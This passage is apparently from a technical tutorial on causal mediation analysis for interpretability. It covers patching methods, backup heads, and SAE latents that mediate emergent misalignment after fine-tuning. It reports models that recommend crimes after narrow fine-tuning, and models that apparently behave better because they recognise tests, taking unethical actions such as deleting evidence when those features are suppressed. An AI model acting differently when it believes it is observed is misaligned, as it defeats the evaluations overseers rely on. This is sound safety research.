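| 1 | 0, patched from the original run | 2 |

Write $Y(w)$ for the output of an ordinary run, with $w = 0$ for the original and $w = 1$ for the edit. Write $Y(w, \phi(w'))$ for a run on $w$ with the feature's value from $w'$. The three effects are then

$$\begin{aligned}
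\text{total effect} &= Y(1) - Y(0) = 12,\\
\text{natural direct effect} &= Y(1, \phi(0)) - Y(0) = 2,\\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= Y(0, \phi(1)) - Y(0) = 6.
\end{aligned}$$

The direct and indirect effects add up to 8, while the total effect is 12. The remaining 4 comes from an interaction between the input and the feature, because the second layer squares their sum, and $(1+2)^2$ is 4 more than $1^2 + 2^2$.

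A second way to measure the indirect effect is to restore the feature's original value in the edited run. This gives $Y(1) - Y(1, \phi(0)) = 10$, which includes the interaction. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) calls this version the total indirect effect, but some work on networks calls it the natural indirect effect, so readers need to check which version a paper reports.

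*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these definitions to gender bias in language models. GPT-2 gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she" after "The nurse said that", and 13.1 times after "The man said that". To find a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it had for "man". They also patched attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. On a set of prompts about whom a pronoun refers to, patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them.

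### Why the same effects are hard to measure in people

As the example of Bo showed, nobody can observe a person's outcome under one treatment while the mediator has the value it would have had under the other. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) explains why, using the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. To learn how much aspirin untreated patients would have taken with the drug, a researcher would have to give them the drug, and then they would no longer be untreated.

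A randomised trial therefore gives the average of $Y(0)$ in one group and of $Y(1)$ in another, but neither of the mixed outcomes. Researchers must infer those from averages, which requires four assumptions, according to *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*. Three are that there are no unmeasured common causes of the treatment and the outcome, of the treatment and the mediator, or of the mediator and the outcome. The fourth is that the treatment does not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

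Randomising the treatment satisfies only two of the four assumptions. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* gives an example in which the fourth fails. The treatment is resuscitation by a bystander, and the mediator is whether the patient's circulation returns before they reach hospital. The patient's heart rhythm may influence both the mediator and later recovery, but ambulance crews record it after compressions have begun and may already have changed it.

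In a network, the experimenter can measure the mixed outcomes instead of inferring them. They can run the same prompt repeatedly from an identical starting state and set the feature directly, overriding whatever normally determines it.

Patching uses the change that the edit causes on each prompt, so it also avoids the error of multiplying two average effects (see the earlier politeness feature example).

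### Direct relative to which features

When all the candidates are SAE latents at one layer, steps 2 and 3 are the same run, because changing one latent doesn't change the others. A latent's direct effect is then its whole downstream effect. The experimenter should not re-encode the edited activations with the SAE, because the latents' directions overlap and the encoder could change other latents unintentionally.

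When the list covers several layers, the two steps give different results. In the small network, changing the feature from 0 to 2 raises the output by 6 if the second layer responds. This is the feature's total effect on the output. If the second layer's output is also on the list and the experimenter holds it at 0, the same change raises the output by only 2, which is the feature's direct effect relative to the longer list.

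In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between early and late latents. They switched off latents that respond to a single word and measured the model's score for that word. The score fell significantly in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE tested. Switching off early latents disrupted the layers that followed, while switching off late ones changed the output directly. An early latent may therefore have a large total effect but little direct effect when the list of mediators includes later layers.

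To find out what produces such a later feature, a researcher can treat that feature as the outcome. Mueller did this with a latent in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists. Marks and colleagues had found the latent by its effect on the next word, but their diagram showed nothing leading into it. Using the latent's activation as $Y$, Mueller found latents for individual numbers, then for sequences of numbers, and then for increasing sequences.

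A feature can also affect other features through the text the model generates, even features at the same layer. Suppose a latent makes the model begin its answer with "Sorry" instead of "Sure". The model reads that word before choosing the next one, so other latents at that layer will have different values for the rest of the answer. The experimenter can measure the direct effect on later words by feeding the model the original answer word by word, but must let the model write a new answer to measure the total effect. The direct effect on the last sentence might be almost zero even if the total effect is to turn a helpful answer into a refusal.

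### Following a path

Patching a feature measures its combined effect on the output through all routes. To measure the effect through one route, the experimenter must change what the feature sends along that route only.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced a procedure for this, called path patching, in a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To measure how one attention head, the sender, affects a later one, the receiver, the experimenter:

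1. records all the heads' activations on the original prompt and on an alternative one;
2. runs the original prompt with the sender's value from the alternative prompt and every other head frozen at its original value, and saves the value the receiver would have had;
3. runs the original prompt again, changing only the receiver to the saved value.

If the receiver is the network's final state, the result is the sender's direct effect on the answer. "Direct" here means that the effect does not pass through any other attention head. It can still pass through the blocks of neurons between the heads, because the procedure lets those blocks respond.

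Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input, then edit some copies and not others. The small network has four paths:

| Path | Effect of the edit along this path alone |
|---|---|
| Input → first layer → second layer → output | 4 |
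| Input → first layer → output | 2 |
| Input → second layer → output | 1 |
| Input → output | 1 |

The first two add up to 6, the feature's indirect effect. All four add up to 8, because the interaction of 4 appears only when the edit reaches the second layer by both routes.

Path patching can also show that an explanation is incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of how a two-layer model repeats earlier text, such as predicting "athan" after "N" once "Nathan" has appeared. The paths in the simplest version of the account explained 28.2% of the behaviour, where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the two heads most responsible. Adding other paths from the same words raised the figure to 48.6%.

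### Estimating thousands of effects at once

Patching every latent separately takes one run each. Marks and colleagues instead used gradients to estimate the effects of all the latents in a small model. The simplest estimate, attribution patching, is the first-order effect again, with the change that the edit causes in the feature as the step:

$$\widehat{IE} = \big(\phi(1) - \phi(0)\big)\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial \phi}\bigg|_{\phi = \phi(0)} .$$

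The gradient estimate needs two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation, however many features there are. In the small network, the slope is 1 and the feature changes by 2, so the estimate is 2, but the true effect is 6. The estimate leaves out the entire effect through the second layer because the slope of a square at zero is zero.

Marks and colleagues reduced this error by averaging the slope at ten points between the original and edited values, a method based on integrated gradients. This gives 6.4 in the small network. In Pythia-70M, attribution patching was accurate for most latents but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where averaging was much more accurate. Averaging takes about ten times as many gradient calculations, and the experimenter has to repeat them for each layer because features that depend on one another cannot share a calculation.

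They also included the SAE's remainder at each layer as a separate candidate. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 latents and remainders accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because each remainder is a whole vector and can hold far more information than a neuron. Removing the remainders from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

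The highest-ranked candidates still need real patches. Even exact patches can mislead, however, if the experimenter changes one feature at a time.

### When either of two features is enough

Suppose an edit switches on features A and B, and the answer changes if at least one of them is on. Removing either one from the edited run doesn't alter the answer, because the other is still on. Inserting either one into the original run produces the edit's whole effect.

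The table compares this case with two others. The total effect is 1 in all three.

| | Either is enough | Both are necessary | Effects add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert A into the original run | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Remove A from the edited run | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Interaction (removal minus insertion) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Mueller therefore recommends both switching a feature off where it is active and switching it on where it is inactive. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components were all active and each was sufficient on its own. Components with the same role usually add to one another's effects, so each one remains detectable.

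Weaker interactions are common. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compared how insertion and removal rank a model's attention heads. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 when the two prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. On the task with Mary and John, it was 0.919 when the prompts swapped the two names, but 0.509 when the second prompt used three different names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15.

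Their explanation is that an interaction needs three things: the edit must change the feature, it must change what reaches later layers by other routes, and the later layers must respond to the two changes in a way that is not simply additive. For a smooth output function,

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_\phi^{\top}\, \bar H\, \delta_B ,$$

where $\delta_\phi$ is the change in what the feature contributes, $\delta_B$ is the change that arrives by other routes, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the output. In the small network these are 2, 1 and 2, which gives the interaction of 4. Similar prompts make the first two small. This also explains why Vig and colleagues found, to their surprise, that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total, since some of their edits changed only a pronoun.

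Neither version of the indirect effect is reliable by itself. In GPT-2 small, one head that copies the correct name into the answer had an effect of 2.58 by insertion, the largest of all 144 heads, but only 0.29 by removal. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one of them did by insertion, because the other prompt had no repeated name for the rest of the mechanism to use.

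### Parts that compensate for one another

A network can also contain backups that do little until something else fails. Mueller illustrates this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown hers. GPT-2 small has backup heads that help supply the name when the experimenter disables the heads that normally supply it.

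Insertion does not reveal a backup that is inactive in both the original and the edited run, because patching it changes nothing in either direction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. It proposes removing the primary components first, then ranking the others by how much their effects have grown.

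Real backup heads vary in how much their effects change when the main heads are disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disabling the main name-copying heads raised one backup's effect from 0.05 to 0.31 and another's from −0.36 to 0.24. But three of the four backups that most resemble the main heads had about the same effect either way.

A dormant backup is not a mediator in the intact network, because it does not carry the edit's effect there. But anyone who plans to block the effect by switching off the mediators needs to know about it.

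Another approach is to prevent later heads from compensating. In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues do this by holding some later heads at their original values while removing a set of heads. Without this restriction, removing GPT-2's main name-copying heads had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. With it, removing the main heads had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60.

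Holding every later candidate head fixed would measure the direct effect but miss any effect that passes through those heads. The researchers therefore average over many choices of which heads to hold fixed. They also train a program, JuntaLearner, to find sets of heads with large joint effects. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them, which reveals heads that matter only in combination.

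JuntaLearner was tested on five tasks in each of three models. One measure was how much performance a model lost when its highest-ranked heads were removed, with extra weight on small sets of heads. JuntaLearner averaged 0.65, slightly above the 0.64 for exact patching of single heads. Attribution patching averaged 0.56, and a version with integrated gradients averaged 0.51. JuntaLearner's clearest gain over exact patching was speed on the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, where training took 14 to 16 minutes and exact patching took up to 97. On the two smaller models, training was slower than exact patching.

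The evidence for holding later heads fixed is mixed. Holding all of them fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made the chosen heads more specific to the task but worsened the other two scores. Training on sets of heads improved every score on all three models compared with training on single heads. The main experiments used only attention heads, so they do not show how well the method would work on thousands of SAE latents.

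Latents show signs of compensation. When Cho and colleagues deleted single-word latents from one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, the word returned to within a factor of two of its earlier rank in 96% to 98% of cases. Latents from two other families were much harder to replace. The researchers suspect the difference comes from how the SAEs were trained, so apparent compensation may reflect the choice of SAE as well as the network.

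### Activations that no prompt would produce

Every patched run combines activations from two prompts. If the experimenter inserts the Texas features into the run on the Oakland prompt, later layers receive features for a Californian city together with features for Texas. The network may behave differently on such mixtures than on any real prompt.

Suppose that two activations, plotted as a point, always lie on a circle of radius 1. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching only the second activation from the second prompt into the first gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so no prompt produces it. Replacing both activations with their averages has the same problem if the points are spread evenly around the circle, because their average is the centre.

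Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce unnatural activations unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also measured three common techniques, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and found that each one's altered activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other.

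Some of these differences are harmless because later layers ignore the direction in which the activation moved. Others activate pathways that natural prompts never use. The output may then change exactly as the researcher predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works. A patch that acts through such a pathway still shows that the feature can change the output, but not that it does so when someone edits the prompt.

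Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for methods that learn which directions to patch. During training, they penalize patched activations for diverging from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced this divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. They describe it as a first step, and it does not apply directly to latents that an SAE has already learned.

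A simpler precaution is to compare prompts that differ as little as possible, which keeps patched activations closer to natural ones and reduces interactions. But very similar prompts can hide part of a mechanism. In the task with Mary and John, swapping the two names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so heads that detect repetition do much the same thing in each. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ranking heads by removal would then place four of these heads outside the top 26, including one that ranked second when the other prompt had no repeated name. Finding these heads requires the less similar pair, despite its larger interactions and greater risk of unnatural activations.

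## Finding the features through which fine-tuning makes a model misbehave

Most of the interventions so far have been edits to a prompt, which leave the network unchanged. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small data set, changes the network, and its effects can spread far beyond the subject of the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the effect largely disappears if the training examples present the same code as material for a security course.

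Training a model on bad advice about a single subject has the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for quick ways to make money. It suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

| Symbol | In this example |
|---|---|
| $W$ | Fine-tuning on bad advice, or leaving the model as it was |
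| $Z$ | The test prompt |
| $X$ | The activations at one middle layer |
| $\phi_i$ | The SAE latents at that layer |
| $Y$ | Whether a grader, usually another language model, judges the answer misaligned |

Two of the conditions behind the 2021 procedure fail here. A typical study has a few fine-tuned models and a few dozen prompts, which is far too little data to estimate weights for a dictionary of at least 100,000 latents, so researchers have steered the latents instead. Fine-tuning also changes the layers after $X$, so its effect can bypass the latents, and this problem is harder to deal with.

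### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer before any fine-tuning. They shortened the list in three steps:

1. They ran the original model and nine misaligned ones on 44 test prompts and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most.
2. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation vector, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
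3. For each of the 40, they found the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment at that strength.

Step 1 tests the first criterion, dependence on the intervention. Steps 2 and 3 intervene on the latent instead of applying the second criterion. Subtracting the ten directions from the misaligned models' activations also reduced misalignment.

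The latent with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask the model to play a character without ethical limits. Amplifying it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine activate on sarcasm or satire.

The size of a latent's rise was a poor guide to its effect. The toxic persona latent had the tenth-largest rise, and none of the nine latents above it made the final list. The other latents on that list ranked between 31st and 573rd.

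Wang and colleagues also found evidence for why training activates the toxic persona latent. When they amplified it in the original model, the model predicted the answers better in every bad-advice data set and worse in almost all the good-advice ones. Activating this latent therefore lowers the loss when training on bad advice, even if nothing else in the model changes.

But the latent can rise without misbehaviour. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the latent rose substantially but the misalignment score stayed at zero. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. Perhaps the latent has no visible effect until it passes some threshold, or the behaviour also needs other changes that come later. More than one latent is probably involved. Amplifying the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts without making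 it less accurate, while amplifying one of the sarcasm latents did reduce its accuracy. No single latent, when amplified, produced the same mix of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

Keeping only the latents that rise can also miss mediators. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* studies fine-tuning in several models and subject areas.

This 2026 study reports that 7–27% of SAE latents changed, and that a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation rose, while latents for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant fell. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, 7–27% would be roughly 9,000 to 35,000, so the first criterion, whether a latent changed, leaves far too many candidates on its own.

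### Latents that both induce and repair misbehaviour

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) searched in both directions, then tested whether blocking the chosen latents during training would prevent misalignment. They worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE with about 131,000 latents at layer 20. To find the latents, they compared the original model with one trained on incorrect financial advice.

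They started with 500 candidates: the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most. Each candidate then went through two steering tests. To test for induction, they pushed the original model in the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the latent and checked whether misalignment increased. To test for repair, they pushed the fine-tuned model the opposite way and checked whether misalignment decreased. If $M(\alpha)$ is the share of misaligned answers at steering strength $\alpha$, a latent's score is

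$$\big[M_{\text{original}}(\alpha_{\text{induce}}) - M_{\text{original}}(0)\big] + \big[M_{\text{tuned}}(0) - M_{\text{tuned}}(\alpha_{\text{repair}})\big].$$

They kept the 40 highest-scoring latents from each half of the pool, about 80 in all. Like Wang and colleagues, they then adjusted the strength for each latent so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. For their main experiments, they considered only latents that showed both some induction and some repair, and used the 20 with the strongest repair.

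The next step was to fine-tune the original model again with an extra penalty. Let $z_k$ be a latent's activation in the model during training and $z_k^0$ its activation in an unchanged copy of the original model reading the same text. $K^+$ contains the chosen latents that fine-tuning had raised and $K^-$ those it had lowered. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2\Big].$$

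The penalty is zero unless a latent moves in the direction associated with misalignment. A larger $\lambda$ makes such movement more costly.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | Negligible |
| 1,000 | 21% | Negligible |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 12% |

These results come from 29 prompts that were not used to choose the latents. The incoherent answers cannot explain the fall in misalignment under the strongest penalty, because even if all of them would otherwise have been misaligned, the total would be about 15%, far below 40%.

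The model continued to give the bad financial advice in its training data, so the penalty did not simply stop it from learning. Penalizing the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment for six other subjects, including law, health and insecure code. At a penalty strength of 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%.

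Nadaf reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0% by removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But removing the chosen directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment cannot show that they mediate only the broad misbehaviour.

### The control comparison

A penalty on any 20 latents might reduce misalignment by making training harder. To check this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the experiment with two other sets of 20:

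| How they chose the 20 latents | Changed by fine-tuning? | Tested by steering? | Effect of the penalty on misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Not checked | No | None |
| Largest change in activation | Yes | No | Partial reduction |
| Full procedure | Yes | Yes | Much larger reduction |

The comparison with random latents is fairly weak evidence. Most latents in a large dictionary are inactive on any given text, so a penalty on 20 random ones may have had almost nothing to act on. The result would be the same even if blocking any 20 active latents prevented misalignment.

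The latents with the largest changes are a much better control. They satisfy the first criterion most clearly, and a penalty on them should constrain training at least as much. Yet blocking them helped less than blocking latents that had changed less but passed the steering tests. This is good evidence that many of the latents that fine-tuning changes most have little to do with the misbehaviour, and that testing their effect on the output is worth the extra work.

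Other variations support the same conclusion. The penalty worked less well when the researchers randomly swapped which latents it kept from rising and which it kept from falling, and also when they penalised only the latents that had risen or only those that had fallen.

The latents also seem to work as a group. As the researchers increased the number of penalised latents from 1 to 20, misalignment fell sharply between 10 and 13. But penalising only the three latents added at that point had a weak effect. One explanation is that the latents can partly replace one another, so if only a few are blocked, training can still produce the same behaviour in other ways.

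### How the misbehaviour returned

The results above come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. After two passes at a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned.

The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, which suggests that training made the model misbehave without changing the 20 latents. But the term covers only the answers in the training data, so the latents could have stayed at their original values on financial advice and still changed on the test prompts.

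The researchers considered three explanations for the return:

- **The latents' meanings had drifted.** Fine-tuning might have changed the activations so much that the SAE no longer described them. But the SAE still reconstructed the layer's activations well, so this seems unlikely to be the main cause.
- **Later layers had taken over.** The penalty acts on layer 20, so layers 21 to 32 were free to produce the behaviour in another way. The researchers therefore froze those layers and trained only the earlier ones. Misalignment still returned.
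- **Other directions at layer 20 carried the effect.** This explanation fits the evidence best.

The strongest evidence came from patching. As the misaligned model wrote each word, the researchers replaced its activations at layer 20 with those of the original model reading the same text. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. Layers 21 to 32 still had their fine-tuned weights, so the changes in those layers were not enough to cause misalignment without the changed activations at layer 20.

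This patch replaced the whole activation vector, including the part the SAE doesn't reconstruct, so it locates the effect at a layer but not in particular latents. The researchers then repeated their latent search on the misaligned model and found a new set of 20, with an average steering score of 14%, compared with 24% for the originals. Penalising 100 latents from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training, although some of the improvement may come from penalising more latents.

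The original 20 latents may still have been the right ones, even though misalignment returned. Gultchin and colleagues define mediators relative to a particular collection of interventions, and longer training under a penalty is a new intervention. Different latents may matter when the penalty strongly discourages the model from using the ones that matter in ordinary fine-tuning.

Freezing the later layers also makes the assumption that $W$ affects $Y$ only through $X$ true by design. When only layers 1 to 20 can change, fine-tuning can affect the answer only through the activations that leave layer 20. In a single pass with the later layers frozen, the penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its usual level. This trade-off is better than in the unfrozen model, as one would expect if changes to the later layers had let fine-tuning bypass the penalty.

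### Producing a behaviour and mediating an effect

Steering shows that a latent can produce or suppress a behaviour, but not how much of fine-tuning's effect passed through that latent. For example, suppose a feature has the value 1 in the original model, and later layers multiply it by 1 to give the output. Fine-tuning raises the feature to 2 and the multiplier to 3.

| Later layers | Feature | Output |
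|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 (original) | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 2 (fine-tuned) | 6 |
| Original | 2 (fine-tuned) | 2 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 (original) | 3 |

Fine-tuning raises the output by 5. Restoring the feature's original value in the fine-tuned model removes 3 of the 5, or 60%. Inserting the fine-tuned value into the original model adds only 1, or 20%. The two figures differ because fine-tuning changed both the feature and how strongly later layers respond to it.

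Steering would make the feature look responsible for the whole change in the output. Adding 5 to the feature in the original model raises the output from 1 to 6, a complete induction. Subtracting 5/3 from it in the fine-tuned model brings the output back to 1, a complete repair. Both tests would also succeed, at slightly different steering strengths, if fine-tuning had never changed the feature.

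Steering experiments change activations much more than fine-tuning does. In their first round of induction tests, Ustaomeroglu and Qu added a vector of length about 10.4 at every token. They further tested a small group of latents whose average activation had changed by at least 0.042 after fine-tuning. If the SAE's directions have a length of about 1, as is common, the steering step was about 250 times that threshold. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the average includes the many tokens on which a latent is inactive, but the steering step was still clearly larger.

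The penalty experiments also do not measure the share of the effect that the 20 latents mediate. A model trained under a penalty has different weights throughout, so the fall from 40% to 21% is a difference between two kinds of fine-tuning. It does not show that the latents mediate about half of the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

To measure the share directly, an experimenter would run the fine-tuned model with the chosen latents restored to their original values, and calculate

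$$\text{share} = \frac{Y(1) - Y(1, \phi(0))}{Y(1) - Y(0)},$$

where 1 stands for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ustaomeroglu and Qu report this figure for their selected latents.

The closest published measurement is of attention heads. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. In each case, they picked the five of 368 heads whose fine-tuned outputs pushed the original model's activations furthest in a direction associated with misalignment. They then replaced those five heads' outputs with the original model's while the fine-tuned model wrote answers.

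| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring five chosen heads | After restoring random heads | Share removed by the chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 41% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 75% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 73% |

The last column assumes that the original model gives almost no misaligned answers. The shares are rough because each rate comes from 144 answers to only nine prompts. For the medical model, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 5.6 to 27.1 percentage points, which corresponds to a share of 14% to 70%. Restoring the heads did not make the answers less coherent.

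Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. When Haseeb and Tahir moved those heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another, they recovered on average between 59% and 119% of the heads' usual effect on which of two prepared answers the model favoured. The three kinds of training therefore seem to act partly through the same heads.

The same experiment should be possible with latents. The experimenter would restore all the selected latents together, since they may replace one another, and freeze the later layers during fine-tuning to rule out effects that bypass layer 20. Random latents would be a weak control here too. A better control would be latents that fine-tuning changed by a similar amount but that failed the steering tests.

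### Dictionaries trained on both models

An SAE trained only on the original model may have no latent for something that fine-tuning introduces. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al.) addresses this by fine-tuning the SAE along with the model and comparing its latents before and after. A crosscoder instead learns one set of latents for both models, with a separate decoder for each. If a latent's vector is much longer in one decoder than in the other, it is more important in that decoder's model.

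Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because small, rare changes contribute little to the reconstruction error. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a training term that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and reserved most of the dictionary for latents that describe this difference. They then had to test only three latents per model by steering, instead of 1,000.

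They tried the method on ten fine-tuned models, including some trained to be misaligned, to believe false facts or to hide a secret word. In each of the ten, it found at least one latent that passed their tests, while the best of the earlier crosscoders did so in six. When they compared two identical copies of a model, the ratio that measures how a latent's length is divided between the decoders stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every latent reserved for differences. A ratio of 0.5 means equal lengths, so the method did not report a false difference.

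In the misaligned models, the method repeatedly found two latents, one that increased harmful answers and one that controlled refusals. Amplifying the first produced strong misalignment in the original model, but suppressing it in the fine-tuned model had a smaller effect. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the latent mainly amplifies harmful behaviour and does little to hold it back. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have created several routes to the same behaviour, each sufficient on its own.

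### Features that grew while a commercial model was trained

Anthropic applied similar methods to one of its own models before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) compares versions of the model saved at different points in its later training. The model behaved better in tests after this training, but the worry was that this was partly because it had learned to recognise tests. Four of the features that had become more active on tests for misbehaviour concerned fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and AI safety.

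The researchers suppressed these four features one at a time, along with ten other directions related to fiction or testing. They used 100 scenarios where the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. Without suppression, the model said in over 80% of scenarios that the situation looked like a test, and it never took the unethical action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also led to unethical actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength led to none. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took unethical actions in about 11% of them.

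The rate of unethical actions rose to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concludes that the growth of the feature for fake or suspicious content probably caused part of the improvement in behaviour, and that other causes also contributed. This conclusion is reasonable, but the size of that part is unknown because the experiment subtracted a fixed vector that the researchers had tuned to have a visible effect. The steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning in some cases, a possibility Anthropic raises about one example in the system card.

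Anthropic also checked whether the four features predicted behaviour without steering, using 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features distinguished ethical from unethical behaviour only slightly better than chance. The features could still account for much of the effect of training. If training raised a feature by the same amount on every prompt, that increase could change behaviour between versions without explaining any of the variation within one version.

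In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. To measure how much of an improvement in test results comes from such features, researchers could run the final model with those features held at their values from an earlier version and count how many of the old misbehaviours return.
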